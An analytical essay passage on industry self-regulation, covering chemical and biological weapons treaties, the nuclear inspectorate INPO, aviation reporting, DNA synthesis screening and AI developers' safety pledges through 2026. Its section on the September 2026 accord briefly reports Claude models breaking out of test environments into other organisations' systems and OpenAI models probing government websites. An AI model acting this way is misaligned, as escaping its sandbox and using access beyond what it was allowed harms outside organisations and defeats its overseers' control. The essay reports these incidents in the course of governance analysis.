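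DuPont's case therefore gives only limited reassurance about developers of frontier AI. DuPont gave up a low-margin product that brought in 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell the replacement. For a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the frontier model is the main product, and there is no safer substitute that a treaty would oblige customers to buy at several times the price. Safety rules might create a comparable market if customers could buy only from developers that met a demanding standard, but developers that expected to meet it would then have a commercial reason to support the rules.

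### Chemical makers and the weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. It opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. Many ordinary industrial chemicals are also ingredients of weapons, so under the treaty companies have to report what they make and, in many cases, admit international inspectors to their plants.

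Large American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. They believed its goal justified additional regulation, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then did research for the US Congress. Their main worry was that inspectors might learn trade secrets. Supporting inspections of one's own factories looks like better evidence of concern than signing a pledge, since the cost, *c*, is plainly above zero. But the companies had worked to reduce that cost, and they had several commercial reasons to accept what remained.

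Chemical companies reduced the cost of complying with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) by helping to write its rules. IDSA (2012), an Indian defence research institute, describes a 1989 conference of governments and industry in Canberra at which the world's chemical industry gave its full support to a ban. In *Industry, business support CWC*, a summary of 1997 Senate testimony, Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, said that his industry had at first shared many of the concerns of the treaty's critics. It had then helped to develop the procedures for inspections and record-keeping, and had put them to "live-fire tests over and over again".

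The final treaty gave companies advance notice of inspections, limited their length, and let companies cover sensitive equipment before inspectors arrived. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the threat of espionage was manageable and that inspections might add only marginally to it, given the other ways to steal secrets. As in Segerson and Miceli's model of negotiated agreements, the companies could influence *c*.

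Public image was probably a second reason, though the evidence is circumstantial. Iraq had used chemical weapons on a large scale in its war with Iran during the 1980s, and no chemical company would have wanted to be associated with poison gas. The industry was also then trying to repair its reputation through its Responsible Care program, and opposing a ban on chemical weapons would have undone some of that effort.

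The industry's interest in protecting its exports was easier to measure. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, a penalty intended for hostile states. If the Senate refused to ratify, American companies would face those restrictions instead. In 1997, *Industry strongly supports CWC*, from the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, cited the manufacturers' association's estimate that this could put $600 million a year in sales at risk. *Business backs the CWC* quoted a letter from Webber that gave the looser figure of "hundreds of millions" and put the industry's total exports at $60 billion.

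The loss would thus have been about 1 percent of exports, and the forecast came from a lobby that wanted the treaty ratified. The United States did ratify it, so nobody found out whether the forecast was right. Even so, the sum was large next to the direct cost of inspections. If a tenth of those sales was profit, the industry stood to lose $60 million a year. At $50 000 per inspection, the top of the range that companies cited from the Office of Technology Assessment, it would take 1,200 inspections a year to cost as much. (This leaves out the value of any trade secrets lost, which was the companies' main fear.)

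Opponents of the treaty said exports were the real reason the industry supported it. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, suggested that the association might support ratification because it hoped to increase sales of dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. The dates suggest that exports were not the whole explanation. The threat of losing $600 million arose only once other countries were about to bring the treaty into force without the United States. That threat can explain why the industry lobbied so hard in 1997, but not why it backed a ban in 1989.

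Another trade benefit may have mattered earlier. The Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1993 that the treaty could eventually lead the United States to relax its own export controls for other members, and thought this would give the industry "a strong incentive" to support the treaty. The companies may also have been concerned about chemical warfare, but their behaviour can be explained without that concern.

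### Drug makers and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. Between 1995 and 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added them. Governments would have declared certain laboratories and factories, international staff would have made routine visits to some of them, and members could have requested an investigation if they suspected a violation.

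American drug companies, represented by the trade association PhRMA, supported the ban on biological weapons but resisted routine visits. They said visitors could learn trade secrets from the layout of a plant, its records or a sample of the microbes it used. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, and the negotiations collapsed. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would do little to catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

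The American chemical industry accepted inspectors and the drug industry opposed them, although both condemned the weapons. Commercial incentives easily explain the difference. Chemical companies expected to lose exports if the United States stayed out of the chemical weapons treaty, while drug companies faced no comparable loss. Chemical companies also had a bad reputation to repair, and Nash noted that drug companies did not.

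However, the two treaties also differed in many other ways. A militarily useful stock of chemical weapons runs to many tons, and the plants that make the ingredients are large. A laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines, and can sterilise the equipment before an inspector arrives. A drug company could therefore argue, without hypocrisy, that visits would expose its secrets without catching any violators. Under the joining rule, a company that cared deeply about germ warfare would still have a small *h* for this protocol if it thought the protocol would not reduce the danger.

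Drug makers mainly resisted the protocol's routine visits to plants that nobody suspected, not all inspection. The chemical weapons treaty defines toxic chemicals so broadly that it already covered parts of the drug and biotechnology industries, and its inspectors could visit any site in a member country if another member accused that country of cheating.

The US government also had its own reasons to refuse. It ran a large programme of defensive research on biological weapons and did not want foreign visitors in those laboratories. Within weeks of the rejection, Americans learned of secret projects that included work on a replica of a Soviet germ bomb. European governments were prepared to accept the draft, even though several of their countries had large drug companies. If pressure from drug companies had been enough to defeat the protocol, more of those governments would probably have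 opposed it. The companies' objections probably strengthened a decision the US government had other reasons to make, so the rejection is weak evidence of what the industry wanted or how much influence it had.

Companies within the chemical industry offer a better comparison, because they all faced the same treaty, government and method of inspection. At the hearing on 15 April 1997, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a witness from Dixie Chemical explained why companies like Dixie had more to fear from inspections than large ones. Large companies mostly sell commodities such as ethylene, whose production methods are published or available under licence. They compete on the size and location of their plants, so an inspector could learn little of value. Dixie made small batches of specialised chemicals by methods it had developed itself. An inspector who saw the temperatures,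 pressures and catalysts would learn the trade secret behind the product.

Other companies complained about the expense. Sterling Chemicals expected to spend at least $200,000 to $300,000 to prepare for and complete a single inspection. Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil refiner, put its reporting costs at up to $500,000 a year for three refineries. The Office of Technology Assessment had found that reporting would be a marginal burden for larger firms and a proportionately heavier one for smaller firms.

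All three companies told the senators that they supported ridding the world of chemical weapons or halting their production. They disagreed with the large producers about a treaty that would cost the three more and, as far as their testimony shows, benefit them less. One would expect this pattern if commercial interest decides which companies back a binding framework.

Only a handful of small companies opposed the treaty, and they were probably not typical. The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, opposed it himself, and *Business backs the CWC* quotes an official of the National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business lobby, who said that its members would not be affected. The contrast between the small companies and the large producers also does not show that the large producers were indifferent to chemical warfare. Their costs were low and their benefits substantial, so they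 would have supported the treaty whether or not the weapons concerned them. The small companies' opposition is more informative. They said they supported a ban but would not give up trade secrets for this version of it, which sets a rough upper limit on how much they valued a ban, though some of them also doubted that this version would work.

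## Self-regulation in nuclear power, aviation and DNA synthesis

American nuclear operators founded and still fund their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whereas the inspectors who visit chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention work for an international body that governments created. INPO is probably the most successful case of companies policing one another in a dangerous industry.

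### Why nuclear operators wanted inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended strict federal standards and said the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities had already begun to plan a body to do this, and that December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, gives one of the fullest descriptions of how INPO works. The commission studied it as a possible model for oil companies.

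Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." This idea gave Joseph Rees's history of INPO its title, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), and *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) draws on Rees to explain it. A country that loses faith in nuclear power can close every reactor, including those of careful operators, because electricity has other sources. Several European countries decided to abandon nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Banks have less to fear from a reckless rival because governments consider finance too important to shut down.

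McCarthy was talking about the survival of companies. Some executives surely also worried about the people living near their reactors, but a utility that cared only about profit still had enough reason to join. It could lose its whole nuclear business through someone else's mistake, and it expected stricter regulation in any case.

Protecting a shared reputation doesn't always make anyone safer. Cristian Trout recounts in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damning information began to emerge about both companies. They abruptly settled under pressure from other nuclear operators, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the lessons people draw from nuclear insurance.)

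### Inspections, grades and premiums

INPO inspects every site about every two years. A team of around 20 people spends two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. About a third of the team are permanent inspectors, and a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest come from other utilities for that one inspection and take what they learn back with them. The team examines management and training as well as equipment, and watches operators deal with emergencies in a simulator.

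Once a year INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives and shows them the grade of every plant, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, about 40 percent of plants received a 1, between 40 and 50 percent a 2, and most of the others a 3 or 4. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. There were only 26 operating companies at the time, so a poor grade was easy to notice. One chief executive described the session to Rees as "management by embarrassment". Morris, another industry executive, told Claims Journal (2010) that when INPO's CEO calls, "you call him back immediately."

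The public never sees the grades. INPO originally sent its written evaluations to the whole industry, but Rees found that officials were "pulling their punches" because chief executives worried about the consequences of candid criticism. INPO then began sending each evaluation only to the plant's owner. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists confidentiality among the reasons the system works, alongside tough language, numerical grades and insurance rates. Confidentiality probably makes inspectors franker, but it also means that people living next to a plant graded 4 cannot find out its grade.

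Nuclear operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage, decontamination and interruptions at their own sites and charges less for plants with top INPO grades. An operator that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and none has ever tried. *Changing Business as Usual* says that NEIL's board would quickly discuss removing a departing operator's cover. Membership is therefore a condition of doing business, and an operator's decision to stay is no evidence of *h*, the value it places on reducing harm to others. Access to this insurance is a strong version of what Olson called a selective incentive.

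Because NEIL is a mutual insurer, its members also pay for one another's accidents. Trout contrasts it with American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies that covers harm to third parties. That pool already insured nuclear operators when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. One accident is poor evidence that an insurer had no effect, and Trout accepts that nobody can say how many accidents there would have been without it.

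The pool seems to have estimated the danger well. A 1981 study, which Trout cites, inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of operating a reactor. A government-commissioned report had put the figure at once in 20,000 years. In an industry with 100 reactors, the insurers' rate would mean one such event every four years, and the report's rate one every 200. A review of actual incidents in 1992 supported the insurers' more cautious estimate.

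The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), not INPO, has the power to close a plant. When Taylor and Wolak wrote, the NRC had about 4,000 employees and a budget of $1 billion, while INPO had 400 employees and a budget of roughly $100 million. The two meet four times a year, and INPO notifies the NRC if it finds serious problems at a plant.

### The shutdown at Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known confrontation was with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's private warnings are now public because Austin, the utility's president, forwarded them to the NRC with a long letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate (Austin 1988).

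INPO inspectors reported declining performance at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade, and Pate wrote to the utility's chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". He followed this with a private meeting in April 1986, and the grade rose to a 4 that autumn. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. Witnesses in the utility's internal interviews described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. The utility showed INPO these interviews only after Pate insisted.

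More than two years of warnings from fellow operators had not fixed the problem. *Changing Business as Usual* states that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for over a year after it received one. The insurer, NEIL, was no more effective. It presumably knew about the problems too, because in 1984 it had required the utility to have INPO send it every evaluation.

Accounts differ on who alerted the regulator. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC's order. In his letter, Pate credits six engineers from General Electric, whom the utility had hired to make its control-room staff more professional. They told management what they had seen, without result, and then went to the NRC. Pate had no obvious reason to play down INPO's part, so his account is probably more accurate.

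INPO had more success once the plant was closed. It assembled a panel of industry figures, which objected that the recovery plan blamed the operators when much of the fault lay with senior managers. In January 1988 Pate told a committee of the utility's board that the operators' conduct was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and that nobody at headquarters had been held to account. He asked the utility to give copies of his letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Trout describes this as leaking, though Austin sent the letter to the NRC at INPO's request. INPO also wanted the public to see it, according to a commissioner of the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1988). Several top executives lost their jobs, and the NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million, the largest it had ever imposed on a company.

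The dates suggest that INPO's power at Peach Bottom depended on the regulator, the NRC, although people in the industry remember the case as proof of INPO's power. Philadelphia Electric's leaders could ignore their peers while the plant was running, but not after the NRC had closed it and they needed permission to restart.

### Whether INPO made plants safer

American nuclear plants produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and about 91 percent in 2010. Automatic emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. Taylor and Wolak cite a statistical study by David and colleagues, which found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after Three Mile Island than before it, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. This pattern is consistent with the industry concentrating on its worst performers.

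It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, but every American nuclear operator joined INPO. Over the same period, the NRC revised its oversight, a joint research institute developed standard safety guidelines, skilled operators bought or took over the running of other companies' plants, and some states began to pay owners in ways that rewarded reliable operation. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so an unplanned shutdown is expensive as well as a safety concern. INPO was therefore mostly asking companies to do things that also made them money, which may be why its record looks so much better than Responsible Care's record on pollution.

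Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, argues that INPO's enforcement is ineffective. INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, so a plant must fall below INPO's standard before it falls below the legal minimum. If INPO's enforcement worked, it would catch the decline in between. It failed to do so at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. That plant and others had to close for more than a year. Lochbaum's argument shows that INPO sometimes fails, but not how often it succeeds, because nobody hears about a plant that improves in time. On balance, INPO probably did make plants safer, though nobody has measured by how much.

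American power companies did not police all their hazards this carefully. *Changing Business as Usual* describes how political opposition blocked the regulation of toxic ash from coal-fired power stations. The utilities that had opposed the rules adopted a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The most likely reason for the difference is that no ash spill would lead the country to close all its coal plants, so each utility had much less to fear from the others' carelessness.

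### Airlines and incident reports

Aviation companies asked for government rules from the start. In the early 1920s, anyone in most of the United States could fly passengers without a licence, and many did so in worn-out military aircraft. Frequent crashes frightened customers, investors and insurers. Industry leaders came to believe that commercial flying would not grow without federal safety standards, and companies could not stop careless competitors from flying. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required licences for pilots and inspections for aircraft, and let the government set air traffic rules. In the joining rule, *R*, the cost of regulation to the company, was negative because companies expected binding rules to bring in passengers.

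Voluntary reporting of mistakes came much later, and goodwill alone was not enough to establish it. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly avoided a crash. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

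The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. But pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the collection of reports. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not if it involved a crime or an accident. The programme is voluntary, but it works because the FAA can punish pilots and has promised leniency to those who report.

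Airlines now share much more than individual reports. FAA's *Air Carrier Roundtable Readout* describes standing forums where airlines and the regulator discuss safety, and a shared system for analysing large amounts of flight data. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) applies this experience to AI, and one lesson it draws is that companies should not compete on safety. Airlines lose fairly little by sharing safety information, because a report about a confusing approach to an airport doesn't help a rival win passengers. An AI developer that describes how its unreleased model evaded a safeguard may have to reveal what the model can do and how the company trained it.

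### Asilomar and the first biotechnology companies

In 1974 a group of prominent biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different sources. One of the group, Paul Berg, had already put off his own experiment, which would have put genes from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

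The biologists had no products to protect, but they had an interest in staying free of outside control. Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, a summer fellowship project at the Center on Long-Term Risk, says that avoiding regulation by outsiders was a large motive for the conference. People can therefore regulate themselves to pre-empt outside regulation even when nobody expects a profit. Still, the pause was a sacrifice for the scientists, who compete to publish first, and they agreed to it before any law required it. Some well-known colleagues, including James Watson, opposed the recommendations.

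The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, made a version of these recommendations a condition of its grants in 1976. Companies that took no federal money did not have to follow the guidelines, but the early biotechnology firms generally said they would. In 1980 the NIH set up a procedure that let firms submit their plans for review without giving up trade secrets.

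Companies had good commercial reasons for this. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered several bills that would have extended the guidelines to industry, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already imposed them on everyone in the city. A company that ignored the accepted standard would also have been in a weak position in court after an accident. The cost of complying, *c*, was falling too, because the hazards that scientists had feared did not appear and the NIH relaxed its rules from the end of 1978. A company that had no concern about escaped bacteria would therefore have made the same promise as one that was very worried.

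### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from manufacturers. Many manufacturers check whether an order resembles DNA from a dangerous germ or DNA that codes for a toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Software compares the sequences, and a trained person then reviews the matches, most of which are harmless. This review is the expensive part of screening.

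Some DNA synthesis firms screened orders before there was any common standard. In 2009 two rival standards appeared. An association made up mostly of German firms wanted a human expert to examine suspicious matches. Two larger manufacturers proposed that software should compare orders with a fixed list of dangerous sequences, which would have been faster and cheaper but easier to get past. By the end of the year, those two had joined other leading manufacturers in a new consortium and adopted a standard that kept human review.

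Loke attributes much of the pressure for screening to customers. Large pharmaceutical companies bought a lot of DNA and wanted their suppliers to screen both orders and buyers. They were better known to the public than the manufacturers and had more to lose from a scandal. Four companies also held about 80 percent of the market, so a few companies could set the standard for most orders. Loke notes that the US government's own guidance was weaker than either private standard.

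That last fact counts against pre-emption as the whole explanation, since companies that only wanted to satisfy the government could have done less. But it isn't evidence of concern about bioterrorism if their biggest customers were demanding more than the government was. In the joining rule, contracts with those customers belong in *b*, the market benefit.

Screening has become harder to sustain because DNA prices have fallen a great deal while the staff time needed for checks has not become cheaper. In a hypothetical example, a $5 check takes 1 percent of the price of a $500 order. If competition cuts the price to $50, the same $5 check takes 10 percent, and a company that skips it can undercut its rivals. Better software can reduce the number of false alarms, but somebody still has to pay for judging the difficult cases.

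The remaining fifth of the DNA synthesis market also matters more than it would for pollution. If companies with 80 percent of an industry's emissions clean up, they achieve most of the benefit. But a terrorist turned away by four manufacturers can still buy from another that doesn't screen orders. A manufacturer that sincerely wants to prevent an attack therefore gains little from screening if its competitors don't, and has good reason to want a law that covers them. A manufacturer that merely wants its competitors to bear the same cost has good reason to want that law too.

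Governments have moved slowly towards such a law. In 2024 the United States adopted a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy from manufacturers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding requirements in December 2025. At the start of 2026, 17 years after the industry's first standards, screening was still mostly voluntary.

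### Concern without a commercial reason

Loke set out to find cases in which private groups had coordinated, with little government involvement, to deal with risks of a technology that were "not obviously related to profit". A group could still have a commercial motive for dealing with such a risk, as the DNA manufacturers did. Even on this broad definition, cases turned out to be rare. From 20 leads Loke selected seven, and dropped the 1926 aviation law for lack of information. The remaining six were:

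- physicists' attempts to keep nuclear research from Germany in 1939 and 1940
- the Asilomar conference
- biology journals' restrictions on dangerous papers
- proposals within the synthetic biology community
- the DNA manufacturers' standards
- an effort in nanotechnology

Loke judged the first two the most successful, and both were the work of scientists. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from Hungary, asked colleagues not to publish results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. His first attempt failed because a group in Paris published anyway. The effort succeeded in 1940, after the war had begun and journals had agreed to let a committee withhold sensitive papers. Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld an important measurement of how carbon absorbs neutrons. Loke found no sign that fear of regulation played any part. The physicists gave up credit for discoveries and gained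 nothing commercially. But they were also taking sides in a war, and several later helped build the American bomb, so they were concerned less about the world in general than about Hitler getting the bomb first.

The General Electric engineers at Peach Bottom are another example of people acting with no commercial motive, though neither Loke nor the histories of INPO present them that way. They reported their own customer, and it is hard to see what they or their employer stood to gain. In all three cases, those who acted without a commercial reason were individuals with technical knowledge. No company in this history is an equally clear example. Company managers may also have been concerned about the risks, but their companies' actions can't settle this, because profit gave them a reason to act in the same way.

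Loke's comparison has large gaps. Loke found the cases by searching the internet, skimming the literature and asking colleagues, then spent one or two hours on each and scored it by judgement. Because Loke looked for specific episodes, the comparison misses industries in which self-regulation grew gradually, and most of the shortlisted cases come from biology. Loke suggests that self-regulation is more likely when the danger is vivid, when the government may step in, when the field is small, and when respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals or big customers support it. These guesses are reasonable, but testing them would also require studying fields that had the same features and in which nobody tried to self-regulate.

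Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, compare aviation and nuclear power more closely, using regulatory documents, incident statistics, industry reports and case histories. They draw four lessons from each industry and use them to make five recommendations for AI industry bodies, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two for regulators. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can be important in governing frontier AI. But they chose these two industries because industry bodies had been key to improving safety there, so their study can suggest how a good initiative works but not how many fail. Both industries also have powerful regulators, so the study offers little guidance on what companies would do without one.

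Companies would need checks on one another even if they were all sincerely concerned about global risk. Trout points to the unilateralist's curse, in which the most mistaken developer creates the danger, however good its intentions. Suppose six developers all want what is best for the world, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 26 percent. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum as a possible beginning of an INPO for AI but thinks it has "a very long way to go".

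### How AI development differs

Nuclear operators all feared the same kind of accident, and they knew that one could close all of them. AI developers also share a reputation, but how much this threatens them depends on how willing the government is to shut the industry down. Trout observes that American administrations of both parties increasingly regard AI as critical to the economy or national security. If that continues, AI developers may come to resemble banks more than nuclear operators, and will have less reason to police one another. Some of the harms people fear from AI would also be harder to trace to a company than a meltdown. If a criminal gets help from a chatbot, investigators may never learn which company's model it was, and a company that expects to escape blame has less reason to worry about its reputation.

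Reactors also change slowly. Most American plants have, or expect to get, permission to run for almost 60 years, so an inspector's experience stays useful and a visit every two years is often enough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the findings of an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They recommend combining periodic audits with continuous monitoring. An AI inspectorate would need much closer access to developers than INPO has to nuclear operators, and developers have more secrets to protect.

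The third difference is competition, and it is probably the most important for understanding motive. When utilities founded INPO, most of them sold power in their own territories at regulated prices. A utility could therefore lend its best engineers to a struggling neighbour without losing customers, and it had little to gain from running a plant past its safe limits. DNA manufacturers compete directly for orders, and a cheaper safety standard appeared in their industry almost at once.

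Some nuclear plants have since moved into competitive markets, and Taylor and Wolak worry about the effect. They put the running cost of a nuclear plant at about $15 per megawatt-hour and the usual wholesale price at $50 to $60, but prices in Texas reached $3,000 during the summer of 2011. At $55, a 1,000-megawatt plant earns about $40,000 an hour above its running cost. At $3,000 it earns nearly $3 million, and a manager who hears an odd noise from a pump has a strong reason to wait until evening before shutting down. A frontier developer about to release a model ahead of its rivals faces the same kind of temptation to put off a safety check, and that temptation may last much longer than a spike in electricity prices.

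## Which AI frameworks developers signed, and how far they complied

AI developers have no equivalent of INPO, the nuclear operators' inspectorate, but they have made many joint promises. Between July 2023 and December 2026, companies at or near the frontier signed at least seven shared pledges and codes:

| Instrument | Main demands | Signers | Notable absentees | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
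| **White House commitments** (2023) | Test models, share information on risks, protect model weights, label AI-made images and audio, publish reports | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and eight others; Apple in 2024 | xAI, Chinese developers | None |
| **Seoul commitments** (May 2024) | Set limits for severe risks and plan what to do if a model crosses them | 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu | DeepSeek and most other Chinese developers | None |
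| **Chinese AI Safety Commitments** (December 2024) | Test models, disclose limitations, secure data and infrastructure, make open-source releases safer | 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek | Foreign companies (a domestic scheme) | None known |
| **EU code of practice** (July 2025) | Document models, respect copyright, manage severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others; xAI in part | Meta | None for refusing, but the AI Act applies anyway |
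| **White House Accord on Super Intelligence**, or Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (September 2026) | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft | None |
| **Paris Call for AI Safety and Security** (November 2026) | Outside testing "where appropriate", shutdown mechanisms, alerts about serious incidents | Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and six countries | Google, Meta | None |
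| **Dumfries House Principles** (December 2026) | Ten principles, including human control, honesty and care for the environment | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Early reports did not name Meta or xAI as signers | None announced |

Anthropic and OpenAI signed all six of the instruments open to Western companies, Google and Microsoft each signed five, and Meta signed at least three. This is roughly the order one would expect if companies join to protect a shared reputation. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on frontier models for their income, whereas Google would still have search advertising, and Microsoft its office software, if a disaster turned the public against AI.

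If concern about global risk led developers to sign, the same two companies would be at the top, because their founders were warning about catastrophic risks from AI before they had much to sell. We therefore can't tell from the signatures which explanation is right, and the refusals are more useful.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The final text of the White House's 2023 *Voluntary AI Commitments* describes them as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". It would be odd for a company that only wanted to avoid regulation to sign this, but the commitments didn't require signatories to support any particular bill.

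The White House also corrected the scope of the pledge, which at first covered no model then on the market. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, it changed the scope to models more powerful than the signer's own best. Under the old wording, a company such as Adobe or Salesforce, which was unlikely to build the industry's strongest model, would have promised almost nothing about its models.

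In Seoul the following May, 16 companies made a more specific promise, to define unacceptable risks in advance. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among them, although the organisers had approached others. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes a very similar domestic pledge that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed seven months later. Its sponsors were a think tank under China's industry ministry and an industry alliance that the ministry guides.

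The risks hardly changed between May and December, but a different body was asking for signatures. Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities closely, so a company that ignored the December one would have risked more than bad publicity. Still, the Chinese developers may have been concerned about the risks in May. Singer thinks their absence from Seoul did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest, and they may have been waiting for political approval.

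The Chinese pledge left out the central requirement of the Seoul commitments, that developers set red lines and plan what to do if a model crossed them. This requirement is also the one most likely to delay a product. Singer suggests that the Chinese government did not want to appear to over-regulate AI while relying on it to help the economy.

The Chinese companies probably did not sign to pre-empt regulation. The same alliance helped draft an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and its recommendations became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that knew this history would have expected the new pledge to lead to regulation. It might still have signed for commercial reasons, because companies that help write a pledge can influence the law that follows.

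### Meta, xAI and the European code

Pre-emption, at least in the simple sense, can't explain why developers signed the EU code either, because the AI Act binds them whether or not they sign. In the joining rule, *b* includes the easier proof of compliance that signatories get, and *c* includes whatever the code adds to the Act.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed, although Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe. Since the companies made similar criticisms, their stated opinions of European regulation can't explain why only Google signed.

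Their businesses may better explain why Google signed the code and Meta refused. Google sells access to its models to European companies through its cloud service, and those customers have legal duties of their own, so a recognised way of showing compliance is useful to them. In 2025 Meta gave away its main models and earned its money from advertising, so it had less to gain from the code. It had also already signed the Seoul commitments, which covered some of the same risks without creating legal obligations. This is only an inference from what the two companies sell. Still, Meta objected that the code went further than the law, which implies that it was unwilling to accept the extra duties voluntarily, even though refusing would bring more requests for information from regulators.

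xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, described other parts of the code as harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions as an overreach. On its face, this is what a company would do if it cared about catastrophic risk and little else, since the chapter it accepted is the one about catastrophic risk. But the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to manage severe risks in any case, so that chapter may have added little to xAI's costs. The copyright chapter affects the data that a developer can train on, which is a much more expensive matter. A company interested only in profit could have made exactly the same choice.

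### The accord of September 2026

Six companies signed the White House accord after a summer of alarming disclosures about AI models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google also made disclosures in September and that OpenAI's models had probed US and Australian government websites.

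At least four of the six signers had recently admitted to an embarrassing failure. This resembles the pattern in Responsible Care, where companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. However, chemical companies had to report their emissions, while AI developers mostly decide what to look for and what to publish. A developer with no disclosed incidents may be safer than the others or may just have done fewer tests.

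On the same day, 29 September, the Senate declined to take up a compulsory alternative. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes what happened. Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. A single objection is enough to defeat such a request, so the Senate never voted on the bill. The bill and the accord would have placed very different demands on developers:

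| | **Warner's bill** | **Accord** |
|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the standards** | A board in the Commerce Department | The companies, which agreed to meet regularly |
| **Access before release** | The board, at least 45 days ahead | An outside auditor, with no set period |
| **Reporting of incidents** | Within 30 days, or 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security | No deadline |
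| **Enforcement** | Binding standards | None |

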